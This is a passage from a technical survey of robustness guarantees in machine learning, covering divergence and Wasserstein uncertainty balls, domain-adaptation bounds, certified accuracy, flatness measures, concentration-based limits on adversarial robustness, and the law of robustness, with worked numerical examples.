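For example, let ℓ(x) = |x| and c(x, z) = |x − z| on the real line. If μ < 1, the adversary always gains by moving a point further out, so the maximum is infinite. If μ ≥ 1, the adversary gains nothing by moving a point. The minimum is therefore at μ = 1, and the worst average loss is the ordinary average loss plus ρ. This equals the Lipschitz bound with L = 1, so no one can improve that bound without further assumptions.

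### Why an f-divergence ball may not help a classifier

With an f-divergence ball around the training data, the adversary can only change the weights of data points, not move them. *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and Lu, 2025) gives the example of a face detector whose training data contain only faces from a majority group. No reweighting of those faces can represent anyone else, so the ball offers no protection to minority groups.

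Hu, Niu and colleagues found a different problem, which arises even when the data include everyone. Suppose that the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and that a classifier has an ordinary error rate e. The adversary wants as much weight as possible on the errors. Because f is convex, spreading this weight evenly over the errors never increases the divergence. The adversary can therefore multiply the weight of every error by r₁ and the weight of every right answer by r₀, subject to

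> (1 − e)·r₀ + e·r₁ = 1 and (1 − e)·f(r₀) + e·f(r₁) ≤ δ,

where δ is the radius. The worst-case error rate is e·r₁. These conditions depend on the classifier only through e, so two classifiers with the same ordinary error rate have the same worst-case error rate, wherever their errors are. Hu and colleagues proved that the worst case rises with e until it reaches 1. Choosing the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate is then the same as choosing the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

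For the Pearson divergence, the worst-case error rate is e + √(δ·e(1 − e)), as long as this doesn't exceed 1. With δ = 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 10% becomes 31%, and 20% becomes 48%. The rates are higher, but their order is the same.

This argument needs the loss that counts errors and a worst-case error rate below 1. In practice, training uses a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, and Hu and colleagues proved two further results for that case:

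- If the model can represent any function and the true distribution is known, robust training has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the training distribution. This holds for many standard losses and any differentiable f.
- With finite data, a limited model and a single real-valued output, any solution that robust training settles on is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss.

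A steeper loss gives outliers more influence, so robust training can produce a different classifier from ordinary training, but not necessarily one that is more robust when measured by errors. This doesn't extend to regression, where training and testing can use the same loss and the steeper version may improve robustness.

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to limit the adversary. The user sorts the data into groups, for example by class or by where someone collected them, and the adversary may change only the weight of each whole group. For the Pearson divergence and a moderate δ, the worst-case error rate becomes

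> e + √δ · (the standard deviation of the error rate across groups).

If every example is its own group, this standard deviation is √(e(1 − e)), which gives the earlier formula. With two equally large groups, a classifier that is wrong on 10% of each has a worst-case error of 10%. A classifier that is wrong on 0% of one group and 20% of the other has the same ordinary error rate, but its worst-case error is 17% at δ = 0.5.

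In tests of linear models on eight datasets, with a KL radius of 0.5 and groups based on class, training against group reweighting gave the lowest worst-case error rate on seven. On a letter-recognition dataset, the worst-case error rate was 36.6% with ordinary training, 34.7% with the ungrouped ball and 22.5% with groups. Training with groups also raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%. The benefit depends on the groups, because the guarantee covers only shifts that change their proportions.

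### What a Wasserstein ball inherits from its ground cost

A Wasserstein ball allows data points to move, and its ground distance determines how much each move counts. If every move counts as 1 regardless of length, the ball becomes a total-variation ball. Jian and Yang (2026) choose this distance in *TPO*, which trains language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers and aims to make the result robust to changes in the mix of user groups. The groups have no natural geometry, so *TPO* treats every switch between them as equally large. For prompts, it uses a separate Wasserstein ball based on distances between embeddings.

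A Mahalanobis cost, (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′) with a positive definite matrix M, weights changes differently depending on their direction. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, note that this lets the ball reflect the scale and correlation of the data. In a bank's table, M can make a difference of ten years in age count as much as a difference of $20,000 in income, which deals with the problem of units. M can also give more weight to changes that produce unusual combinations of features. If two standardized features have a correlation of 0.8 and M is the inverse of their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis cost is 1.1 for raising both by 1, and 10 for raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1.

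In linear regression, the ground cost determines which weights the training favours. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build on a known result for a cost equal to the squared L_q size of the change in the input, with an infinite cost for changing the target value. For a ball of radius δ and regression weights β, the worst average squared error is

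> (√MSE + √δ · ‖β‖_p)², where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and MSE is the ordinary average squared error. An L_∞ cost therefore adds an L_1 penalty on the weights, and an L_1 cost adds an L_∞ penalty. For the one-pixel weights (1, 0, …, 0) and the averaging weights (0.01, …, 0.01) from the earlier example with 10,000 pixels, the norms in the penalty are 1 and 100 under an L_∞ cost, 1 and 1 under L_2, and 1 and 0.01 under L_1. The ranking reverses just as it did for robustness to attacks on single inputs.

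Wang and colleagues also assign infinite distance to shifts in some directions. If an older model with weights θ is already trustworthy, they forbid any shift that would change its predictions. The penalty then measures how far the new model's weights β are from the nearest multiple of θ, so a larger radius pulls the new model toward the old one instead of toward zero.

### An experiment with three ground costs

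Yang, Zhou and Lu compared ground costs using the Sinkhorn distance, a variant of the Wasserstein distance that adds a divergence penalty to the transport plan and is easier to compute. They trained logistic regression on CIFAR-10 photographs, each compressed to 250 features, and changed only the ground cost.

| Ground cost | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| L_2 distance, squared | 68.89% |
| L_1 distance, divided by 5 | 56.4% |
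| L_∞ distance, multiplied by 2 | 71.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that L_2 and L_∞ are the more reliable choices. But the three transport costs differ in scale as well as in norm, and only the L_2 distance is squared. A change of 0.1 in all 250 features has a transport cost of 2.5 under L_2, 5 under L_1 and 0.2 under L_∞. Training used the same weight on the transport cost each time, so the adversary's penalty for this change was 25 times smaller under L_∞ than under L_1. The 15-point gap between the L_∞ and L_1 accuracies could come from the norm, the scale or both. A fairer test would tune the scale separately for each norm. In a linear regression on synthetic data, the choice of transport cost made almost no difference.

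### How large should the ball be?

Kharitenko and colleagues describe the usual aim as a ball large enough to contain the true distribution but without distributions that could not realistically occur, since guarding against those makes decisions needlessly cautious. In high dimensions, a Wasserstein ball around a sample can't easily do both. With n samples in d dimensions, where d is above 2, the W_1 distance between the sample and the true distribution typically shrinks only like n^(−1/d). Halving the distance therefore takes 2^d times as many samples, a factor of 1,024 in 10 dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which gives a factor with 925 digits. Photographs fill only a small part of pixel space, so the true rate for them is better, but it can still be slow.

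A common reply is that a guarantee needs only the worst average loss in the ball to be at least as high as the true average loss, so the ball doesn't have to contain the true distribution. A sample estimates one average much more accurately than a whole distribution. For example, if a model's loss has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average loss over 10,000 samples is within 0.01 of the true average about 95% of the time, in any number of dimensions. If the loss also has a Lipschitz constant L of 1, and the worst distribution in a ball of radius ρ raises the average loss by the full Lρ, a radius of 0.01 is enough. Covering the true distribution in 10 dimensions would take a radius of roughly 10,000^(−1/10), or 0.4. This calculation assumes one model chosen before seeing the data. Searching among many models requires a larger radius, depending on how varied they are.

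The reply deals with sampling error, not a real change in the world. Chen, Li and colleagues distinguish two uses of the radius. It can allow for error in estimating a fixed distribution, or it can represent an opponent's power to change the distribution. Past data can help set the radius for the first use, but they don't show how far a future distribution will move.

A ball can also be too cautious because of its shape. In an example from Kharitenko and colleagues, two independent disturbances share an unknown distribution, the loss is half their squared difference, and the worst average loss is ρ. An ordinary Wasserstein ball that contains all the possible independent pairs also contains pairs in which one disturbance is always the negative of the other, and their average loss is 2ρ. A radius small enough to exclude these dependent pairs would also exclude some of the independent ones.

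### A discrepancy tied to the model class

Total variation counts every event on which P and Q differ, including events that no model under consideration could pick out. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues proposed a distance that depends on the models. According to *Pseudo-Trilateral Adversarial Training for Domain Adaptive Traversability Prediction* (2023), they objected that the L_1 divergence, which is total variation up to a constant factor, can't be estimated accurately from finite samples and can make the bound unnecessarily large.

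Their replacement, the HΔH-divergence, considers pairs of classifiers from a class H. In the form used by *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), it is

> D_H(P, Q) = the largest |Pr_P[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)] − Pr_Q[h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)]| over all h₁, h₂ in H.

The bound on the new error rate of any classifier h in H is then

> error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + D_H(P, Q) + λ,

where λ is the lowest sum of the old and new error rates that a single classifier in H can achieve. (*Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) writes half the divergence in this bound, which corresponds to a definition twice as large.)

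To prove it, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D_H higher on the new data than on the old data. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

For the 100 points on a line, let H contain the classifiers that answer "yes" above some threshold. Two such classifiers disagree on an interval, and the drift changes the number of points in any interval by at most one, so D_H is 0.01 although total variation is 1. D_H is also 0.01 for the jump. But if H can pick out individual points, D_H for the drift rises to 1, the same as total variation. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) reports that a related divergence for single classifiers exceeds its sample estimate by at most a term that depends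 on the sample size and on the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings the class can produce. The paper thus describes the same trade-off, in which a simpler class has a more reliable estimate but the guarantee covers only models in that class.

### Certified accuracy under a Wasserstein shift

Adding noise to the inputs makes a Wasserstein guarantee for accuracy possible, even for a network with no useful Lipschitz constant. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) chose Wasserstein distance because total variation is 1 and KL divergence is infinite for distributions that don't overlap. Their model adds random noise to each input once and classifies the result. Let ψ be a concave function such that the total variation distance between the noisy versions of any two inputs at distance t is at most ψ(t). If the data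 distribution moves by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε, accuracy changes by at most ψ(ε).

The proof combines the two earlier bounds. For each pair in a coupling, the total-variation bound limits the change in expected accuracy to ψ(d(x, x′)). Because ψ is concave, the average of these limits is at most ψ of the average distance, which is ψ(ε) at most for the cheapest pairing. With Gaussian noise and L_2 distance,

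> ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2·σ)),

where erf is the error function. For σ = 0.5, the drift of 0.01 can change accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, although the unaltered datasets have no points in common. A Wasserstein distance of 1 allows a change of 68 points, even if it comes from a jump that affects only 1% of the data.

The guarantee concerns overall accuracy, so individual predictions may still change. However, it only requires the attacker's average change across images to stay within a limit, so the bound still holds if the attacker leaves some images alone and changes the vulnerable ones more.

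Kumar and colleagues also replaced pixel distance with a distance for colour shifts. It measures how much scaling of the red, green and blue channels is needed to turn one image into another, and it is infinite if no scaling works. A strong tint is then a moderate change, although it is large in L_2. One version of their model, which uses a randomly chosen colour channel, has a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 at every Wasserstein radius under this distance. The figure covers only changes in colour balance. A slightly blurred photograph is infinitely far from the original, so a shift that blurs even a few photographs is outside every Wasserstein ball.

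### Allowing for drift and jumps together

A real shift can combine a drift with a jump. If every point moves by 0.01 and 1% of the mass then moves by 100, W_1 is about 1 and total variation is 1, so neither of the basic bounds is useful for a loss between 0 and 1. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues use a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which has two radii. Every point may move by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of the mass may then move anywhere. Applying the two bounds in turn limits the change in average loss to

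> L·ε + (b − a)·ρ,

which is 0.02 for the combined shift if L and b − a are both 1. Setting ε to zero gives a total-variation ball. Setting ρ to zero gives a ball in which no point may move further than ε, a stricter condition than a limit on the average.

They apply this to conformal prediction, which produces a set of labels guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method scores how badly each label fits the input. It then uses separate calibration data to find a threshold that 90% of the correct labels' scores don't exceed, and includes every label that scores at or below it. The guarantee assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

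If the scores themselves shift within a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, the worst case has an exact formula:

> highest possible 90% threshold = (the old threshold for 90% + ρ) + ε.

Suppose the old scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ε and ρ are both 0.01. The ordinary threshold is 0.90, which covers only 88% of correct labels after the worst shift. Raising the quantile level by ρ and then adding ε gives a robust threshold of 0.91 + 0.01 = 0.92, which restores 90% coverage. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same two adjustments for safe planning. If ρ reaches 0.10, the worst shift can make 10% of the scores arbitrarily high, and no finite threshold guarantees 90% coverage.

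The distance between inputs still matters, because a shift of at most ε in the data moves the scores by at most kε, where k is the Lipschitz constant of the scoring function in the chosen norm. For a neural network, k can be large or hard to bound. Aolaritei and colleagues avoid this difficulty in most of their analysis by placing the ball directly around the distribution of scores. This makes the formula exact, but someone then has to justify ε as a change in scores rather than in images.

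### When the labels change

No distance between input distributions can measure a change in how inputs relate to labels. Suppose a bank's applicants have the same distribution of ages and incomes as last year's, but a recession causes defaults among people who would previously have repaid. The distance between the two years' inputs is zero under all four measures, yet a model that was always right last year could now be wrong about many applicants.

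The bound for a model class accounts for label changes only through λ. If every yes-or-no label reverses, any classifier's old and new error rates add up to 1, so λ is 1 even though D_H is 0. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes more generally that reducing the divergence between samples can be insufficient if no model has a low error on both. Calculating λ requires labels from the new distribution, which are often missing when someone needs the guarantee.

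Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues exclude such changes by assigning them infinite distance, so their certificate applies only if every input keeps its label as it moves. Another option is to measure distance between joint distributions of inputs and labels. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball does this, and Jian and Yang's training method has a separate radius for the probability that a preference label flips. A guarantee can then cover some relabelling, but unlabelled data still isn't enough to check whether the real change is within the radius.

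Reducing the distance between old and new inputs can hide a classifier's errors on the new data. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* describes learning a representation that makes old and new inputs as hard to tell apart as possible. If the old and new data each contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, such a representation could place the new cats where the old dogs were, and vice versa. The two input distributions would then match perfectly, but a classifier that labeled every old animal correctly would mislabel all the new ones.

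## Generalization bounds that rest on Lipschitz constants or flatness

A generalization bound limits the gap between a model's training error and its error on new data from the same distribution. Unlike a robustness certificate, it guarantees nothing about a ball, and it uses distance only in its proof, to argue that a sufficiently smooth model can't have memorized its training data. A poor choice of distance usually makes the bound too large to be useful, but doesn't make it false. The choice matters more when researchers use a distance-dependent quantity, such as flatness, to predict which of two models will do better on new data.

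### The covering argument

Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels by the sign of a score f with Lipschitz constant L, and f is on the correct side of zero by more than γ for every training image. Any image within γ/L of a training image then gets the same label as that image. The amount of data needed therefore grows with the covering number, the number of balls of radius about γ/L needed to cover the input space. Von Luxburg and Bousquet showed in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions* (2004) that the idea works in any metric space.

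Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, gave a short proof:

1. Before looking at the training data, divide the input space into cells of diameter at most γ/L, and split each cell by correct label. Call the number of resulting cells K.
2. If a cell contains a training example, the classifier is right about everything in that cell.
3. The share of the n training examples that land in a cell is close to the cell's true probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the differences over all cells add up to at most √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n).

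The classifier can be wrong only in cells without training examples, so its error rate on new data is at most the sum in step 3. Their general theorem allows the loss to vary by up to ε within a cell and adds ε to the bound.

The two-pixel classifier labels an image "bright" if its total brightness s is at least 0.6. If s is more than 0.2 away from this threshold for every training image, a cell can have an L_∞ diameter of 0.1, because the Lipschitz constant of s is 2 in that metric. A hundred squares cover the space, and K is 200. By the formula, about 29,000 examples are enough to keep the error rate below 10% with 99% confidence. With ten pixels and the same L and γ, the same guarantee requires 10 billion cells and 2.8 trillion examples. The bound is still correct for CIFAR-10 images, but it is useless because they require 10^3,072 cells.

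Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013), in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, reached a similar count by asking how many points a smooth score can label in every possible way. If two points have opposite labels and each has a margin of γ, their scores differ by at least 2γ, so the points must be at least 2γ/L apart. The number of such points is therefore at most the number that fit into the space at this spacing, which is no more than

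> (L · diam/γ)^ddim.

Here diam is the largest distance in the space, and ddim is its doubling dimension. The doubling dimension is log₂ λ, where λ is the smallest number of half-radius balls that is enough to cover any ball. For two-pixel images under L_∞, balls are squares, and covering a square takes four squares with sides half as long, so the dimension is 2. For the brightness classifier, the formula gives (2 · 1/0.2)² = 100. The final error bound has larger constants but the same exponent.

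The argument needs only a metric, so it also applies to edit distance between texts, which Euclidean distance between vectors cannot reproduce without heavy distortion.

### How a change of distance affects the dimension

The table repeats the calculation for the brightness classifier under four distances. The last is the square root of L_∞ distance, which is also a metric and has the same convergent sequences as L_∞ distance.

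| Distance | Lipschitz constant of s | Largest cell diameter | Square cells | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 29,000 |
| L_2 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 100 | 29,000 |
| L_∞ | 2 | 0.1 | 100 | 29,000 |
| √L_∞ | 2 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 2.8 million |

The same 100 squares work for all three norms, because a square with sides of 0.1 has a diameter of 0.2 in L_1, 0.14 in L_2 and 0.1 in L_∞. If distance is instead the square root of the L_∞ distance, a cell of diameter 0.1 has an L_∞ diameter of 0.01, so there must be 100 times as many cells. The classifier, the data and the true gap between training and test error are the same in every row.

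With d pixels, halving the cell diameter multiplies the number of cells by 2^d under any L_p norm and by 4^d under its square root, so taking the square root doubles the dimension. A bilipschitz change from d₁ to d₂, where c · d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ C · d₁, leaves the exponent of L/γ the same but can multiply the number of cells by up to about (C/c)^d. Between L_2 and L_∞, this factor can reach (√d)^d, which is 100,000 for ten pixels and has more than 5,000 digits for CIFAR-10.

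The dimension also affects how fast the bound improves with more data. Von Luxburg and Bousquet found that on the d-dimensional unit cube with Euclidean distance and d ≥ 3, their measure of complexity shrinks like n^(−1/d), the same slow rate as the Wasserstein distance between a sample and the true distribution. If the square root doubles the dimension from 10 to 20, halving this measure takes about a million times as much data instead of about a thousand. The bound by Gottlieb and colleagues shrinks at least about as fast as 1/√n in any dimension, but only once n exceeds roughly (L · diam)^ddim. They note that some such minimum is unavoidable, because with much less data a nearest-neighbour classifier keeps a substantial error rate on some distributions.

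Every version of the bound limits the same quantity, so a researcher can calculate it under several distances and keep the smallest result, with a small correction for having tried several. The distances must be fixed before training. If someone instead used a pseudometric that is zero whenever the trained classifier gives two inputs the same label, two cells would cover the whole space, or four after splitting by correct label, and the bound would be tiny even for a classifier that had memorized random labels. Xu and Mannor rule this out by requiring that the cells not depend on the training data.

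Real data may also need far fewer cells than the whole input space. In *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013), the complexity of Lipschitz functions depends on the dimension of a simpler set near the data and the data's distance from it, not on the dimension of the surrounding space. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) replaces the covering number of the whole space with a quantity calculated from the training samples, and reports exponentially better bounds on common datasets. Both improvements still depend on the distance used to define the nearby set or the cells.

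Functions can rank differently by complexity even when the distance metric is fixed. Von Luxburg and Bousquet compared two ways of placing the same four points in a vector space. Both preserve every distance exactly, but each leads to a different measure of a function's complexity. One function scored 0.17 and another 0.25 under the first measure, but they scored 0.37 and 0.28 under the second, so a method that prefers the simpler function would choose the first function under one measure and the second under the other. They also wrote that they had assumed a meaningful distance from outside knowledge, although in practice people often estimate distances with a heuristic that may not be sensible for all the data.

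### Flatness and the rescaling of weights

Flatness involves distances between settings of a network's weights rather than between inputs. A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change a little, and sharp if it rises quickly. The weights at a flat minimum don't need to be specified precisely, so they can be described briefly, which suggests that the network has not memorized much. Researchers have also observed that the flatter minima found by standard training tend to generalize better.

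*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that most measures of flatness depend on how the weights are scaled. The argument uses the same rescaling that undermined comparisons of hidden distances in knowledge continuity. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number c and dividing the next layer's by c leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). But the rescaling changes the weights, and the loss can be much steeper at their new values.

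For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs w₂ · ReLU(w₁x) and is trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1. For positive weights, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 1. At any such point, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction is w₁² + w₂².

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output at x = 1 | Largest curvature | Highest loss within distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
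| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100 | 0.50 |

Both rows describe the same function, so they have the same error on every test set. The last column is high in the second row because a Euclidean ball of radius 0.1 reaches w₂ = 0, where the network outputs zero for every input. Dinh and colleagues applied this idea more generally by shrinking one layer until its norm equals the radius of the ball, which must then contain a constant function.

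For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they proved that any minimum with nonzero curvature has an equivalent copy with arbitrarily large curvature. Rescaling can't make a minimum arbitrarily flat in this example, since w₁² + w₂² is at least 2 when w₁w₂ = 1, but other changes of parameters can. In weight normalization, a common way of writing a network's weights as a length and a direction, the direction vector's own length doesn't affect the function. Stretching this vector flattens the minimum in those coordinates, and shrinking it sharpens the minimum.

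Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help either. In the example, this region is a strip of infinite area around the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Dinh and colleagues showed that the volume is also infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided that neither layer's weights are all zero, so all of these minima are equally flat by this measure.

Their result shows that flatness alone can't explain the observed link between flatness and generalization. It doesn't refute the link, because standard training doesn't produce all rescaled copies of a network equally often. They couldn't find the same problem for one measure, which uses the highest loss only within a random subspace of the weights.

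Even without rescaling, flatness can fail to guarantee generalization, depending on the data and the architecture. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found settings with two-layer ReLU networks in which some of the flattest possible models fail on new data. Removing the effect of scale would not solve this problem, because the flattest model is already at least as flat as all of its rescaled copies. In some of these settings, algorithms that search for flat minima also fail, while in others they still find models that generalize. There are also settings in which flatness provably guarantees generalization.

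### Margin bounds built from layer norms

Spectrally normalized margin bounds, which Bartlett and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoid the problem with layer scales. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is its Lipschitz constant in L_2, and the product of these norms is the same upper bound on L that designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks use. The margin bounds grow with this product divided by the margin γ, and with a correction made from ratios between different norms of the same layer. Multiplying one layer by c and dividing another by c changes neither the product nor the ratios. For the two sets of weights in the table, the products are 1 · 1 = 1 and 10 · 0.1 = 1.

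However, some changes that preserve the function change the product of the spectral norms. Suppose that two layers, with ReLU units between them, each pass two values through unchanged. Both spectral norms are 1, so their product is 1. Multiplying the first hidden unit by 10 and the second by 0.1, then undoing both changes in the second layer, leaves the function the same. But each layer now multiplies one of the values by 10, so both spectral norms are 10 and their product is 100.

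Invariance alone is not evidence that a bound is tight or predictive. A score that assigns 1 to every network predicts nothing, even though it is invariant to everything. A network's true Lipschitz constant depends only on the function the network computes, but the covering bound based on it would still require an impossible amount of data for CIFAR-10.

### Softmax shifts and a proxy for flatness

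Relative flatness was an attempt to correct for scale by combining curvature with the size of the weights. In the two-weight network, the curvature with respect to w₁ alone is w₂², and multiplying it by w₁² gives 1 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a simpler upper bound that other researchers had used in place of relative flatness. It applies to the last layer of a classifier and equals

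> ‖W‖_F² · ‖h‖_2² · (1 − ‖p‖_2²),

where h is the vector of features entering the layer, W has one row of weights per class, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and ‖W‖_F² is the sum of all squared weights.

The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector v to every row of W changes every score by v·h and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Relative flatness doesn't change either, but the proxy does. For example, with two classes, weights 1 and −1, and a single feature h = 1, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 and the proxy is 0.42. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the probabilities the same but increases the proxy to 42. Larger shifts can make the proxy arbitrarily large.

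Ordinary conventions also change the proxy. Statisticians often choose a reference class and set its weights to zero, which here means replacing 1 and −1 by 2 and 0. The proxy is then 0.84. Opazo proved that, for any number of classes, the proxy under this convention, averaged over the possible reference classes, is twice the proxy for centred weights, whose rows average to zero. For five trained CIFAR-10 networks, the 50 reference-class versions had proxies 1.94 to 2.05 times as large as the centred ones. Without a deliberate shift, the effect was small. The proxies started at 1.10 to 1.12 times their centred values, and training brought this ratio close to 1.

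The shift matters more if the proxy is part of the training objective, because two copies of the same classifier can then diverge during training. Opazo tested 45 pairs of models. The two models in each pair made the same predictions, but one had been shifted until its proxy was 100 times as large. After a single training step, the predictions differed in every pair. For the five CIFAR-10 networks trained end to end, the largest difference in a predicted probability was then between 0.99 and 1.

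Subtracting the average row of W from every row before calculating the proxy repairs it. This gives the smallest value any shift can produce, and it kept the paired models aligned almost to the limits of computer arithmetic. But the repaired proxy is still loose. In networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock), it was 103 to 108 times as large as relative flatness.

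### A missing term in a flatness certificate

Opazo's second finding concerns a robustness certificate that Walter and colleagues derived from the proxy in 2026. The certificate bounds how much the loss on one example can rise when the input changes. For a small change of size r, a loss usually rises by a first-order term proportional to r plus a curvature term proportional to r². The certificate leaves out the first-order term because the network is at a minimum of its average training loss, but at such a minimum the slopes for individual examples only have to average to zero. This problem would remain even if nobody ever shifted the weights.

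Opazo's counterexample has three training examples at the same input, x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best prediction gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, which is too low for the two examples labelled 1 and too high for the third. Changing x to 0.99 raises the loss on an example labelled 1 by 0.00232. The certificate's expression gives 0.000011 for this increase, which is too small by a factor of more than 210.

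Trained networks show the same error. Across five CIFAR-10 networks and 2,048 images, Opazo moved each feature vector in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3% of the vector's length, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term allowed. The corrected bound restores the first-order term:

> rise in loss ≤ ‖g‖_2 · ‖d‖_2 + D²‖d‖_2²/8,

where d is the change in the features, g is the gradient of the example's loss, and D is the largest Euclidean distance between two rows of W. In the counterexample, this gives 0.0023165, just above the true rise of 0.0023158. It also removes the dependence on softmax shifts, because adding the same vector to every row changes neither g nor the distances between rows.

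The repaired certificate covers a Euclidean ball around the features. Certifying the input still requires choosing an input distance, bounding the Lipschitz constant of the network that computes the features, and dividing the radius by that bound.

### Concentration and unavoidable adversarial examples

In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point is close to any set that contains half of the probability. This is an example of concentration of measure, and several researchers have used it to argue that adversarial examples are unavoidable. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) explains that the amount of concentration under a given distance limits how robust any model can be. If every classifier errs on at least a fraction α of inputs, the limit depends on the smallest probability that can lie within ε of an error region of that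 size.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved results for data on a sphere and in a cube. They considered a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space. On a sphere in n dimensions, a random image of this class is misclassified, or lies within ε of an input with a different prediction, with probability at least

> 1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

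Here ε is distance along the sphere and V is the class's highest density divided by the uniform density on the sphere. If n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and the class is spread evenly over half the sphere, fewer than one image in three million is classified correctly and has no adversarial example within ε.

The theorem also holds in L_2 and L_∞, because neither distance is larger than the distance along the sphere. But this radius is not small in L_∞. Each coordinate of a typical point on this sphere is about 0.02 in size, and two random points usually differ by about 0.1 in L_∞, so an attacker with an L_∞ radius of 0.1 can often replace one point with an unrelated one.

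On the cube of images with values between 0 and 1, changing the norm removes the guarantee. For L_2, Shafahi and colleagues obtained a probability of at least

> 1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class. For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, an L_2 change of 1 is enough for all but 0.06% of the images. On CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values, this is small compared with the cube's L_2 diameter of 55.4. The same formula applies to L_∞, but there the cube has a diameter of 1 in any number of dimensions. At an L_∞ radius of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

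A better proof could not fix this in general. Suppose the correct label depends only on whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5, and the classifier checks this pixel. If images are spread evenly over the cube, an L_∞ change of 8/255 can reverse the prediction for only 6% of them, however many other pixels there are, while an L_2 change of just over 0.5 can reverse it for all of them. The premise that a set containing half of the cube comes close to nearly all of it, relative to the cube's diameter, fails in L_∞. However, Shafahi and colleagues found a more useful L_∞ bound for classes to which the classifier assigns only a small part of the cube. At least one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes must get such a small part.

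The density premise fails under any distance if a class of images fills only a thin surface inside the cube, because U is then infinite. In that case the theorem does not apply. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the main cause of vulnerability is the data distribution, not the number of dimensions.

Under these theorems, a changed prediction is also a failure even when the correct label changes too, as in the one-pixel example. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a separate line of results in which only inputs near a region where the classifier is wrong count as failures. Those results require such a region to exist, and they also depend on concentration under the chosen distance.

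### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, used concentration to relate a model's smoothness to its size. Consider a model with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, they proved that its L_2 Lipschitz constant must be at least about

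> √(nd/p).

A model with about n parameters can fit the data, but keeping its Lipschitz constant bounded takes about nd parameters. The theorem assumes that some of the label noise is unpredictable, that the model's output depends smoothly on parameters of moderate size, and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. The last condition means that for every function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of a value at least t away from the function's average is at most

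> 2 · exp(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant.

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of 1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a smooth function can't be near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so one of the two labels is hard to fit. The chance that the function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, so it is unlikely to fit the labels unless p is at least about nd/L².

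This proof does not require Euclidean distance. Bubeck and Sellke point out that it works whenever isoperimetry holds, but that for other distances, such as earth-mover (Wasserstein) distance, it is difficult to find realistic data that satisfy it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to more kinds of data and to models with several outputs.

Changing from L_2 to L_∞ can make the isoperimetry premise false. Images distributed uniformly over a cube satisfy it in L_2, once the cube is rescaled to have diameter 1. In L_∞, the brightness of the first pixel has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it differs from its average by at least 0.25 in half of the images, no matter how large d is. Isoperimetry would require this fraction to approach zero as d grows.

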